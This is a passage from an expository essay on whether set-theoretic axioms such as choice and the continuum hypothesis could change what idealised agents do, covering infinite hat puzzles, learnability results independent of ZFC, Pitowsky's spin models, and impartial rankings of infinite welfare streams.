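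The strategy can still exist if the axiom of choice is false. In some models of ZF, the axiom fails only for collections of much larger sets, so the players can still choose their representatives. A team that replaced the axiom with its negation alone would no longer know whether a winning strategy exists.

### What the players would need

The strategy is useless to a player who can see only finitely many hats. Every finite pattern of hats occurs in every class, so seeing the first billion hats does not rule out any class. A measurable function of the hats, by contrast, almost depends on only finitely many of them, as Eldredge explains. An agent that takes in a finite amount of information before it acts can therefore approximate a measurable strategy, but it cannot begin to follow the one from the axiom of choice.

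The players would also need to know the representatives. Eldredge imagines that they hire a remote consultant who works out a strategy and sends it to them over a link that can carry countably many bits, which is more than any real link can carry. The consultant could use a standard code to send a strategy made of Borel functions, which are built from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits of sequences. But Borel functions are all measurable, so the team would still lose. To send a winning strategy, the consultant would need either uncountably many bits or a special code that would itself have to reach the players somehow.

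If every real number belongs to Gödel's constructible universe L, the players can agree to represent each class by its first member in the order of L. This short rule describes the strategy completely, but it does not enable an agent to carry it out. No computer could apply the rule, because finding the first member may require searching through infinitely many stages of L. If some real numbers lie outside L, the rule leaves some classes without a representative.

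The hat puzzle has also come up in a physics debate about the no-signalling principle, which says roughly that distant parties cannot send messages just by choosing what to measure. *Comment on 'The axiom of choice and the no-signalling principle'* (2026) notes that the winning strategy assumes players with unlimited memory and computing ability. It adds that nonmeasurable strategies do not define random variables, so the usual formula for an experiment's statistics may be meaningless for such strategies.

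### When a strategy does not determine the guesses

In another version of the puzzle the players guess one at a time, and everyone hears the earlier guesses. Player 0 sees all the later hats and counts how many of them differ from the representative. This number is finite, and player 0 uses their own guess to announce whether it is even or odd. Player 1 sees every hat from player 2 onwards and can work out their own colour from the announcement. Each later player works out theirs from the announcement, the correct guesses made since then and the hats they can see, so only player 0 can be wrong.

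In *When Strategies Do Not Determine Play*, Hegedűs and Kovács (2026) tried the same strategy with a player at every point of the line from 0 to 1. The players guess in order of position, and each sees the hats of everyone further along. Each hat is coloured 0 or 1. If every hat is a 1 and the representative of that class also has a 1 everywhere, the player at position 0 announces that the number of differences is even. If every later player then guesses 1, they have all followed the strategy correctly.

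But they might all guess 0 instead. Then the player at position *t* hears only 0s from earlier players and sees only 1s on later ones. The players may have chosen, as another representative, the assignment with 0s up to and including *t* and 1s after it. The player at *t* would then conclude that their own hat is a 0. If the players have chosen such a representative for every *t*, every guess of 0 also follows the strategy. There is no next player after player 0, so no particular player makes the first mistake.

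The players could therefore agree on a complete strategy and follow it perfectly without that determining whether nearly all of them were right or all of them were wrong. Hegedűs and Kovács count a strategy as a solution only if it fixes a single sequence of guesses for each assignment of hats. They conjecture that for players on any set of real numbers, some strategy meets this condition with at most one wrong guess.

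### Predicting the present from the past

In another 2008 paper, Hardin and Taylor applied the axiom of choice to prediction. Let *f* be any function, however irregular, that gives the state of some system at every moment, with moments represented by real numbers. Bajpai and Velleman (2015), in *Anonymity in Predicting the Future*, describe an agent at each moment who sees every earlier value of *f* and has to guess the current one. Hardin and Taylor proved that the agents have a strategy under which all but countably many of them guess right, whatever *f* is.

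The strategy starts with a well-ordering of all possible histories, which exists by the axiom of choice. At each moment, the agent takes the first history in the ordering that matches everything so far and predicts that history's current value.

*Proving Induction* (Paseau 2011) gives the proof. Suppose the agents are wrong at two moments, an earlier one and a later one. Any history that fits the evidence at the later moment also fits the evidence at the earlier one, so the later agent's history cannot come before the earlier agent's in the ordering. The two histories also differ, because the later agent has seen what happened at the earlier moment and uses a history that gets it right, while the earlier agent's history got it wrong. So the later agent's history comes strictly after the earlier agent's. An endless sequence of wrong moments going back in time would therefore give an endless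 sequence of histories going back in the ordering, which a well-ordering does not allow.

The moments when the prediction is wrong are therefore well-ordered in time. Any such set of real numbers is countable, since there is a gap after each member (except the last, if there is one) and each gap contains a different rational number. A countable set of moments has total length zero, so for any fixed *f*, an agent placed at a random moment would correctly predict the value of *f* at that moment with probability 1.

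This ability would be very useful, but the guarantee applies only if time is continuous and the agents observe all of it. In Paseau's example, someone makes observations only at the whole-numbered times from 0 to 100. All 101 predictions could be wrong, consistent with the theorem, because every finite set of times is well-ordered. An AI that updates its beliefs in discrete steps is in the same position. Even in continuous time, the agent would need a complete record of the past and a well-ordering of all possible histories, and the axiom implies that such an ordering exists but does not specify one.

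### Choosing an advertisement

Machine learning theorists have found tasks whose solvability depends on set theory even when the axiom of choice is true. The best known is in *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017), a revised version of which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2019.

The 2019 version begins with a website operator who has to choose which advertisement to show the next visitor. Each advertisement appeals to a particular set of visitors. The operator does not know who will visit next, but has a sample of past visitors and wants the advertisement most likely to appeal. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) gives an example with four visitors. One advertisement appeals to visitors 1 and 4, another to visitors 2, 3 and 4, and a third to visitors 2 and 3. The obvious method is to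 pick the advertisement that appeals to the most people in the sample.

In the abstract version, the visitors are the real numbers from 0 to 1, and every finite set of them is an advertisement. The learner sees a sample from an unknown probability distribution concentrated on countably many numbers, and has to name a finite set whose probability is close to the highest possible. Ben-David and colleagues call this "estimating the maximum", or EMX. The required sample size may depend on how accurate and reliable the result must be, but not on the distribution.

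The learner's finite set has to include numbers that are not in the sample. If the distribution is uniform over a billion numbers and the sample contains a thousand, the sampled numbers alone cover at most a millionth of the probability.

This would be easy if the visitors were natural numbers. The learner could name every number up to the largest in the sample. After *m* draws, the chance that the next number is larger than all the previous ones is at most 1/(*m* + 1). Taylor compares this with how the Allies estimated German tank production in the Second World War from the serial numbers of captured tanks. The simplest estimate is the highest serial number found so far. This method fails with real numbers because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number.

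### A game of compression

Ben-David and colleagues reduced the learning task to a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends some of them to Bob. Bob must reply with a finite set that includes all of Alice's points. Alice could always succeed by sending every point, so the question is whether some fixed number is enough, however many points she receives.

If *k* points are enough, the learner can work out Bob's reply to every possible message of up to *k* points from its sample and combine the replies into one finite set. Suppose the sample and the new visitor together make up *m* + 1 draws. Alice's message about all of them contains at most *k* draws, and Bob's reply covers the others, so the learner can miss the new visitor only if the visitor is in Alice's message. The new visitor is equally likely to be any of the *m* + 1 draws, so the probability of a miss is at most *k*/(*m*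 + 1). Ben-David and colleagues also proved the converse, that a successful learner for this task gives Alice and Bob a successful strategy.

The number of points Alice must send depends on how many points there are to choose from. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of natural numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger size, ℵ₂ for the one after that, and so on. The smallest size larger than all of these is ℵ_ω.

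| Size of the set | Points Alice must be allowed to send |
|---|---|
| Finite | 0 |
| ℵ₀ | 1 |
| ℵ₁ | 2 |
| ℵ₂ | 3 |
| ℵ_ω or larger | No fixed number is enough |

For a set of size ℵ₁, Alice and Bob agree on a well-ordering in which every point has only countably many predecessors, and on a numbered list of each point's predecessors. Alice sends whichever of her points comes last in the ordering, along with whichever of her other points is furthest down that point's list. Bob replies with the last point and everything on its list up to and including the other point she sent. Alice must send one more point for each step up in size, to ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and so on. Choosing the orderings and lists uses the axiom of choice.

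To see why fewer points are not enough, suppose two were enough for a set of size ℵ₂. Take a subset of size ℵ₁. Bob's replies to messages from this subset are all finite, so together they cover at most ℵ₁ points, and some point *x* of the larger set is in none of them. If Alice receives *x* along with points from the subset, her message must include *x*, because otherwise Bob would leave it out. But they can agree on *x* in advance, so Alice doesn't need to send it, and they could play on the subset with just one point. By the same argument, they could then play on a countably infinite set with no points. Bob would then always give the same finite reply, which can't contain every point Alice might receive.

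The learner for the numbers from 0 to 1 therefore exists exactly when the continuum, the size of the set of real numbers, is smaller than ℵ_ω. ZFC does not settle this. If ZFC is consistent, it has models where the continuum is ℵ₁, as the continuum hypothesis states, and models where the continuum is larger than ℵ_ω.

All these models satisfy the axiom of choice, so the learner's existence depends on the size of the continuum and not on choice alone. An agent could accept the axiom and still not know whether the task is possible. If some agent could attempt the task, this would be a problem for a broader version of Yudkowsky's view, on which no question about large infinite sets can affect an agent.

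### No learner resembles an algorithm

Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, argues that no agent could. He considers the version of the game in which Alice receives *m* + 1 points and must leave one out. If her rule is continuous, moving the points very slightly changes her message only slightly, so she cannot suddenly switch from leaving out the third-smallest point, say, to leaving out the fourth. One can move from any set of *m* + 1 points to any other without two points meeting, so she must always leave out the point in the same position in the order. Sliding that point between its neighbours doesn't change her message, so infinitely many sets produce the same message, and Bob's finite reply cannot cover them all.

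Hart shows that a similar argument rules out every Borel measurable rule, and that a Borel measurable learner would give Alice such a rule. So there is no Borel measurable learner, however large the continuum is. This also rules out any learner computed by an algorithm that reads the digits of its inputs and writes out the digits of its answer, because such an algorithm computes a continuous function, and Borel functions include all continuous functions and many more. Hart therefore suggests that the title of the 2019 paper, *Learnability can be undecidable*, should have been "EMX-learning is impossible".

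He also doubts that the real numbers were needed, since a website could label its visitors with rational numbers instead. The rationals are countable, so a learner could number them and use the method of naming every label up to the highest-numbered one seen. He leaves open whether this would make a useful learner.

In the 2019 version, Ben-David and colleagues similarly traced the problem to a definition of learnability that requires a learning function rather than a learning algorithm. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) studies learners that must be computer programs. Even then, some questions about learnability are independent of ZFC. No algorithm can decide in general which classes are learnable by programs, so if ZFC proves nothing false about arithmetic, there are infinitely many classes for which it cannot settle the question.

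This is the same kind of independence as in the halting problem. Sterkenburg defines a version of learnability that also requires a program to calculate the necessary sample size, and shows that it can be expressed as an arithmetical statement with three alternating quantifiers. By the conservativity theorem, the axiom of choice cannot help settle such a statement. The axiom therefore has no influence when the learner must be a program, though ZF still leaves some cases open.

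### Learning from positive examples only

Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra found another such task in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (November 2026). The learner sees only examples that belong to the category it is trying to learn. Medical records, for instance, list confirmed cases of a disease but seldom show that someone does not have it. The learner must choose its answer from a fixed class of hypotheses, and both leaving out members of the category and including nonmembers count as errors.

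The key example uses an infinite set A and an infinite list of extra points called markers. Each hypothesis is either a single point or A plus one marker. If the learner sees several different points of A, the correct hypothesis must be A plus some marker, but the learner cannot tell from the sample which one. If the learner picks the wrong marker, and that marker is common in the population, the learner makes many errors.

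A learner that can toss coins solves this easily. It picks a marker at random from a long list, so that any particular marker is unlikely to be the one it picks. ZFC proves that this works. A deterministic learner has to get the same effect by letting its choice of marker vary with the sample. Whether it can do so depends on the size of A:

- If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can assign a different real number to each point of A. It finds a rational number that divides the sample into two reasonably large parts, counts the observations below it, and uses the dividing number and the count to select a marker. No particular count is very likely, so neither is any particular marker.
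- If A is large enough, every deterministic learner fails. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado, for any sample size there is an infinite subset of A on which the learner gives every sample of distinct points the same marker, or answers every one with a single point. In the first case, one can make that marker a common nonmember. In the second, the learner leaves out nearly everything.

"Large enough" here means larger than any set one can get from the real numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra give A the size ℵ_ω. In some models of ZFC this is large enough for every deterministic learner to fail, and in others it is smaller than the continuum, so a learner exists. An axiom that makes the continuum larger than ℵ_ω would therefore guarantee a learner but make the website task impossible, since that task requires a continuum below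 ℵ_ω.

The class is very simple by the usual measure, VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can divide into members and nonmembers in every possible way. Its VC dimension is only two. In the standard setting, where the learner sees both positive and negative examples, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable. The new result also shows that no measure of the same general kind could determine which classes are learnable from positive examples alone without randomness.

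The result allows learners that no computer could run. Even so, set theory could make a difference only to an unusual agent, one that uses no random numbers, ignores the order of its observations (since a random order supplies random bits), and distinguishes among at least ℵ_ω possible observations. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra prove in ZFC that, for every domain smaller than ℵ_ω, three combinatorial conditions determine exactly which classes a deterministic learner can learn. This covers all countable domains, including that of any system that stores its data as finite strings of symbols.

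They also list earlier independence results for learning class ratios (2020), for sorting items into many categories (2025), and for bandit problems (2023), where the learner finds out only how well its own choices did. These results build on the compression game, so they too depend on the sizes of infinite sets.

### Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

If set theory affected the results of physical experiments, an agent might have to take it into account even without using an infinite strategy. The best-known candidate for such an effect is a model of spin that Itamar Pitowsky built in 1982 using the continuum hypothesis. Spin is a property of particles that gives one of two results when measured along any direction.

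Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of these results. In a hidden-variable model, each particle has a predetermined result for every direction. In 1964 John Bell proved that no such model can match the predictions of quantum mechanics if measuring one particle cannot influence a distant one. His proof used averages over the hidden variables. Pitowsky hoped to avoid Bell's conclusion by assigning the results with a nonmeasurable function, which has no average.

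Farah and Magidor (2012), in *Independence of the existence of Pitowsky spin models*, proved that ZFC does not guarantee that such a function exists. There is none in the random real model, which is made by using forcing to add many random real numbers to a model of ZFC. Since the function exists if the continuum hypothesis is true, its existence is independent of ZFC. The axiom of choice holds in both cases, as with the learning tasks.

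Farah and Magidor acknowledge that they have no example of a physically meaningful statement whose truth depends on set theory. They still think the result somewhat supports the conjecture that scientific consequences could help decide between set theories.

Kellner (2018), in *Pitowsky's Kolmogorovian models and Super-Determinism*, reaches the opposite conclusion, partly because one can prove Bell's result by counting. Take pairs of particles that always give opposite results when measured along the same direction, and consider three directions at 120 degrees to one another. If the first particle in a pair carries one of two possible answers for each direction, at least two of its three answers must be the same. Measuring the first particle along one of those two directions and the second along the other would then give opposite results. So in any list of such pairs, there are two directions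 for which the results agree at most two-thirds of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that they agree three-quarters of the time for any two of the three directions.

This argument uses only a finite list of answers, so it does not matter whether they came from a measurable function. With 50,000 pairs, the gap between two-thirds and three-quarters is far too large to be due to chance. Pitowsky replied by changing the rules of probability so that several properties can each be certain even though no particle has them all. Kellner argues that this amounts to superdeterminism, in which the hidden variables also control which measurements the experimenters choose.

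*Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025) calls Farah and Magidor's theorem the closest established precedent for a link between set theory and the foundations of physics. It adds that the theorem does not make the frequencies in ordinary quantum experiments differ between universes of set theory. An agent betting on such an experiment should offer the same odds whether or not Pitowsky's function exists.

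### A game with no measurable equilibrium

The axiom of choice itself matters in one example from game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Robert Simon's *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* (2003) describes a three-player game that has many equilibria if the axiom of choice is true, but none in which the players' strategies are measurable.

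The game begins with a fair coin toss for every integer. Each player receives partial information about the results, which leaves finitely many possible sequences of tosses, and then chooses between two moves. The payoffs depend on the moves and on the toss for 0.

The axiom becomes relevant when one tries to describe an equilibrium for the whole game. Two sequences are linked if some player cannot tell them apart. Each player is always uncertain among finitely many sequences, so following the links from any sequence reaches only countably many others. The sequences therefore fall into separate countable clusters, and what happens in one cluster has no effect on any other. Each cluster has an equilibrium, but an equilibrium for the whole game requires choosing one for each of uncountably many clusters.

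Once a player in this game has received their information, they have only finitely many sequences to consider. If they can predict the other players' moves in those cases, they can calculate which of their own moves is better, but the difficulty is in making that prediction. A theory that recommended an equilibrium to all three players would have to specify the same selection from the clusters for all of them, and the axiom of choice does not specify one. Players who believe the axiom know that suitable selections exist, but this gives them no reason to expect any particular move from one another.

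The problem also arises only if the players have infinitely detailed information. If the game used finitely many coin tosses, it would have finitely many strategies, and John Nash's theorem would guarantee an equilibrium without the axiom of choice.

### Agents who could make infinitely many choices

The strategies discussed so far have been out of reach because agents have finite inputs, memories and time. The philosopher Alexander Pruss asks what would follow without these limits. In *Infinity, Causation, and Paradox* (2018), he defends causal finitism, the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes, partly with paradoxes based on the axiom of choice.

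Applied to the hat puzzle, the argument is roughly that if infinitely many choices could take place, and a later action could depend on all of them, the players would not need a rule for selecting representatives, because a separate helper for each class of assignments could pick a member at will. If the players could also consult these picks and take in all the hats they can see at once, they could carry out the winning strategy. Yet each player's hat is decided by a fair coin toss that is independent of everything the player can see. It seems absurd that people with no information about their own hats could be sure that all but finitely many of them would guess right.

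One could respond by rejecting the axiom of choice, but Pruss thinks the mistake is the assumption about causes. Each guess depends on infinitely many hats and picks, so causal finitism rules it out. The axiom can still be true as a claim about sets, because the existence of a choice function does not imply that anyone could use it.

A defender of infinite agents can reply that the result is surprising but not contradictory. The intuition that each player has only an even chance of being right comes from ordinary probability theory, which applies only if the player's guess is a measurable function of the other hats. Under the winning strategy, this condition fails for infinitely many players, so their individual chances are undefined and do not conflict with the certainty that the team will win.

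If Pruss is right, no possible agent could use these strategies, so the puzzles are not counterexamples to Yudkowsky's claim. If such agents are possible, the claim is false for some of them. A team that believed the axiom of choice would know that a full set of representatives exists and would have a reason to try to assemble one, while a team that believed that every set of real numbers is measurable would think the attempt hopeless. But once the helpers had picked the representatives, the players could use them without holding any view about the axiom.

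## Agents whose goals refer to infinite structures

The agents discussed so far wanted money, correct guesses or a reactor that stays safe. But a utility function can assign value to anything, including things the agent will never observe. Whether a mathematical statement affects what an agent does therefore depends partly on what the agent values.

Wanting the axiom of choice to be true would not change an agent's behaviour. If its utility is 100 higher when the axiom is true, every action gets the same extra 100, so the best action doesn't change. The axiom affects the agent's choice only if it changes the value of some actions relative to others. For example, an agent might gain 10 by carving a true statement about sets on a wall and lose 10 by carving a false one. It would carve the axiom if it believed the axiom and the negation if it believed the negation, so the flip effect is as large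 as it can be. If the agent gives the axiom a probability of 0.5, carving either statement has an expected utility of 0. Learning whether the axiom is true would then be worth 10, but no proof from ZF could settle the question.

This agent is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that flipping the belief changes nothing. He could reply that the goal is as meaningless as the question it depends on, but that assumes the question is meaningless, which his argument was supposed to establish from the agent's behaviour. A more natural reading is that he means agents whose goals concern the physical world. On that reading, the hard cases are goals that don't mention set theory but turn out to depend on it.

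### Beings inside very large sets

In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue on second-order logic, a logician wrote that it was hard to see how the higher infinities, those that require taking the set of all subsets infinitely many times, could be relevant to physics. Another reader replied that if such large sets exist, some of them may contain intelligent beings who simulate our universe and act according to what they see us do. What happens in those sets would then depend logically on our choices. This reader did not know whether this was true, or how much we ought to care, but wanted an AI to be able to consider the question without being limited by its designers' choice of mathematical language.

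An agent can care about the inhabitants of some enormous set without being able to learn about them. If it thought the set likely enough to exist, it could reasonably give up resources to benefit them, even if it would never see the benefit, just as people can care about what happens after they die. A goal differs in this way from a bet, which needs an observable event to trigger the payout.

Learning whether the set exists is much harder. An agent might rule the set out by finding a contradiction in the axiom that asserts its existence, but failing to find one would be weak evidence at best, since a consistent axiom can still be false. The agent's probability that the set exists would therefore depend almost entirely on its initial assumptions.

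Even an agent that was certain the sets existed would have trouble acting on that belief. A universe of sets large enough to contain a being who rewards an action also contains one who punishes it. To decide, the agent needs a weight for each being, which the axioms of set theory don't provide. Giving more weight to larger sets does not help much, because there is no largest size.

The suggestion also gives less reason to think the axiom of choice has meaning than to think statements about large sets do. A computer program that simulates our universe and responds to it can be encoded as a natural number. If mathematical existence is enough to make a being matter, arithmetic already contains many beings that matter, and they are the same in Gödel's universe L as in the full universe of sets. The axiom could make a difference only to beings too complicated for programs to imitate, and the comment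 gives no reason to think it would.

### Impartial rankings of endless futures

A more ordinary goal leads directly to the axiom of choice. Suppose an agent cares about the welfare of every future generation and thinks there may be infinitely many. It has to compare infinite streams of welfare, such as (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), where each number is one generation's welfare.

One can avoid the difficulty by discounting, which means multiplying each generation's welfare by a factor that shrinks with time, so that the sum is finite. Many utilitarians reject this as unfair to later generations. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that the practice "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Economists usually express the alternative as two conditions on a ranking:

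- **Strong Pareto:** if no generation is worse off in one stream than in another, and at least one is better off, the first stream ranks higher.
- **Finite anonymity:** rearranging the welfare of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good.

The second condition covers only finite rearrangements because allowing all of them would contradict the first, strong Pareto. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …) has infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, and so does (1, 1, 0, 1, …), which differs only in its first entry. Each is therefore a rearrangement of the other, but strong Pareto ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, …) higher.

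*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) points out that the two conditions also describe a single agent that receives a payoff every day forever and does not mind waiting. The problem therefore also arises outside ethics.

The conditions leave many pairs of streams unranked. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete ranking satisfies both conditions. A ranking is complete if, for any two streams, it either ranks one higher or counts them as equally good. Svensson started with the comparisons the conditions require and used the axiom of choice to extend them to the remaining pairs.

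### Breaking a tie with an ultrafilter

The need for choice is easiest to see in a pair of streams whose running totals keep overtaking each other:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stream B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total for A so far | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total for B so far | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A's lead | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

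A is ahead after every odd-numbered generation and B after every even-numbered one. The overtaking criterion, one of the explicit rules that Zame lists, ranks a stream higher if its lead eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. Neither stream keeps such a lead, so the criterion doesn't rank them. Comparing long-run averages doesn't rank them either, since both streams average 1.

To get a verdict for every such pair, one has to decide which sets of generations are decisive. A free ultrafilter does this. It is a collection of sets of natural numbers with the following properties:

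1. For every set of natural numbers, either the set or its complement is in the collection, but not both.
2. If two sets are in the collection, so are the numbers they have in common.
3. If a set is in the collection, so is every larger set that includes it.
4. No finite set is in the collection.

In the resulting ranking, described by Lauwers (2009) in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, one stream is at least as good as another if the set of generations at which its running total is at least as high belongs to the ultrafilter. Property 1 makes the ranking complete, and property 2 ensures that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Property 4 prevents any finite group of generations from determining the ranking. Without it, the ranking could compare totals up to generation 100 and ignore all later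 generations.

By property 1, the ultrafilter contains either the odd numbers, in which case A ranks higher, or the even numbers, in which case B does. Both kinds of ultrafilter exist if the axiom of choice is true, and the two conditions on the ranking give no reason to prefer either.

Lauwers considers a stronger form of anonymity that would settle this pair. It allows rearrangements within successive blocks of equal length, however many blocks there are. Swapping the two generations in each block of two turns B into (2, 0, 2, 0, …), which strong Pareto ranks above A, so B is better. But the stronger condition doesn't settle some pairs in which the lead alternates at ever longer intervals. For example, one stream could have a welfare of 1 in generation 1 and 2 in generations 4, 16, 64 and so on, while the other has 2 in generations 2, 8, 32 and so on, with 0 everywhere else. The first is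 ahead in generation 1, the second in generations 2 and 3, the first in generations 4 to 7, and so on. No fixed block length removes this alternation, and ultrafilters that satisfy the stronger condition can still disagree about these two streams.

Another possible way out is to discount only very slightly, but this violates finite anonymity. Zame lists a rule that ranks one stream above another if its discounted sum is higher for every discount factor δ close enough to 1. The rule ranks A above B, because A's discounted sum is higher by δ(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), but it also ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …).

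### Why no definition gives a complete ranking

Zame proved that the difficulty does not come from using ultrafilters. He assumed only finite anonymity and weak Pareto, which requires a stream to rank higher if *every* generation is better off, with welfare levels that can be any number from 0 to 1. Any complete ranking that meets these conditions is nonmeasurable. The proof supposes that a measurable ranking exists and derives a contradiction:

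1. Draw two streams at random, choosing each generation's welfare independently. By symmetry, the first is as likely to rank above the second as below it.
2. Rearranging finitely many generations does not affect which stream ranks higher. By a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, an event with this property has probability 0 or 1. The two strict outcomes are equally likely and cannot both happen, so both have probability 0. Two random streams are almost certainly equally good.
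3. Some particular stream *s* is therefore exactly as good as almost every other stream.
4. Take the streams in which every generation has a little room for improvement, and raise everyone's welfare slightly. If the raises shrink fast enough for later generations, the improved streams still have a probability above one half, so some of them must be exactly as good as *s*. But each one ranks above its original, and almost all the originals are also exactly as good as *s*, which is a contradiction.

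No such ranking exists in Solovay's model, where every set of real numbers is measurable, so ZF with dependent choice cannot prove that one exists. Zame also showed that even ZFC cannot prove that any particular definition gives such a ranking, including definitions that mention a real number and any ordinals.

The paper also mistakenly claimed that any strict ranking that treats generations impartially must fail to rank almost all pairs of streams, in a technical sense of "almost all". In a correction to the paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen used the axiom of choice to construct a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity and strictly ranks almost every pair. Zame had used a step that is valid only for measurable sets. The proof of nonmeasurability still works because it starts by assuming that the sets are measurable.

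Lauwers showed that the problem remains when each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1, if a stream must rank higher whenever infinitely many generations are better off and none is worse off. Such a ranking implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set, which is a way of colouring the infinite sets of natural numbers red or blue so that every infinite set has infinite subsets of both colours. To colour a set, Lauwers cuts time into blocks at the numbers in the set and compares two streams, one with welfare 1 only in the odd-numbered blocks and the other with welfare 1 only in the even-numbered blocks. The set is red if the second stream ranks higher, and blue otherwise. Removing the smallest number from the set makes the two streams nearly trade places, so every red set has a blue subset. Every blue set also has a red subset, which can be found by removing more numbers where necessary.

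Dubey and Laguzzi later proved, in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020), that these rankings require strictly more of the axiom of choice than nonmeasurable or non-Ramsey sets do. They also proved that a ranking satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity gives a set without the property of Baire. Using the property of Baire removes the need for Solovay's assumption about an inaccessible cardinal, as it did for the hat puzzle. *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) extends the Baire result to weak Pareto when the welfare levels are the integers.

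Explicit complete rankings exist under weaker conditions. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a stream to rank higher if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. If the welfare levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, one can rank the stream with fewer generations at level 0 higher. If both streams have the same finite number at level 0, one compares the numbers at level 1, and so on. An explicit numerical ranking of this general kind exists exactly when no subset of the welfare levels is ordered like the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …). If some subset is, as when the levels are all the numbers from 0 to 1, every complete ranking is nonconstructive.

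| A stream must rank higher if … | Welfare levels | Is there an explicit complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity? |
|---|---|---|
| Every generation is better off | 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Every generation is better off | All numbers from 0 to 1 | No |
| None is worse off and all but finitely many are better off | 0, 1, 2, … | Yes |
| None is worse off and all but finitely many are better off | All integers | No |
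| None is worse off and infinitely many are better off | 0 and 1 | No |
| None is worse off and at least one is better off | 0 and 1 | No |

The explicit rules are crude. The counting rule ranks A and B equally because both have infinitely many generations at 0. For the same reason, it gives the same rank to a future that alternates between 0 and 1 and one that alternates between 0 and 1,000, which few people who care about future generations would accept.

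### Following a ranking that nobody can specify

An agent that maximises expected utility could not use a ranking like Svensson's even if it were given one, because the expected-utility formula needs a real number for each stream. As Zame notes, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no assignment of real numbers to streams satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The agent would have to work from the ranking itself or use a richer number system.

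Suppose the agent does work from the ranking. As with the hat strategy, the axiom of choice implies that a complete ranking exists but doesn't specify one. If every set were in L, the order of L would specify one. But the ranking of A and B would then depend on how someone happened to number the formulas of set theory, which is a strange basis for a decision about future generations.

A real agent, however, needs to compare only the streams that it can describe, for example with a program that prints each generation's welfare as a fraction. There are only countably many programs, so one can list all the pairs of these streams. Going down the list, whenever the two conditions and the earlier verdicts leave a pair open, one can settle it by an arbitrary fixed rule, such as always preferring the stream whose program comes first. Because the rule makes every choice, ZF proves without the axiom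 of choice that this produces a complete ranking of all the streams on the list.

No algorithm could carry out the whole procedure, because none can even check whether two programs print the same stream forever. But everything involved can be encoded as natural numbers, so the question of which of two programs ranks higher is arithmetical, and the axiom of choice cannot help to prove the answer. The axiom matters only for ranking all possible streams, most of which no program can print and no agent could consider.

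In practice, an agent choosing between A and B would use whatever rule its designer had given it for ties. Neither believing nor disbelieving the axiom would tell it which stream to prefer. The belief could affect a designer still looking for a complete and impartial formula, since someone who thought no complete ranking existed would stop looking. But Zame's theorem about definitions gives a designer who accepts the axiom nearly as good a reason to stop.

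### Infinitesimal credences

Hyperreal numbers are the obvious candidate for a richer number system. They extend the real numbers with infinitely large numbers and with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the usual construction, each infinite sequence of real numbers represents a hyperreal, and two sequences represent the same hyperreal if the set of places where they agree belongs to a chosen free ultrafilter. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal. The value of a welfare stream can be the hyperreal that its running totals represent. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … then represents A's lead over B, which equals 1 or −1 depending on the ultrafilter.

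Some philosophers also use hyperreals for credences, an agent's degrees of belief. A fair lottery might have one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. If credences are real numbers, the agent's credence that any given ticket will win must be 0, as though that ticket could not win. An infinitesimal credence seems to describe the situation better.

But the choice of ultrafilter then affects the probabilities. In a fair lottery with *n* tickets numbered from 1, the chance that the winning number is odd is 1/2 if *n* is even and 1/2 + 1/(2*n*) if *n* is odd. An agent that treats the infinite lottery as the hyperreal limit of these finite ones considers odd and even equally likely if its ultrafilter contains the set of even numbers, but considers odd more likely by an infinitesimal amount if it contains the set of odd numbers.

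It is unclear what could make one of these the agent's actual credence. If the agent is offered the same prize on odd or even, the second credence requires it to choose odd, but an agent with the first might choose odd too. Adding a penny to the prize on even makes both agents choose even, because an infinitesimal advantage is worth less than any real sum of money. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued that no physical facts about an agent could determine which infinitesimal credences it has. *On mathematical realism and the applicability of hyperreals* (2019) quotes and disputes his argument.

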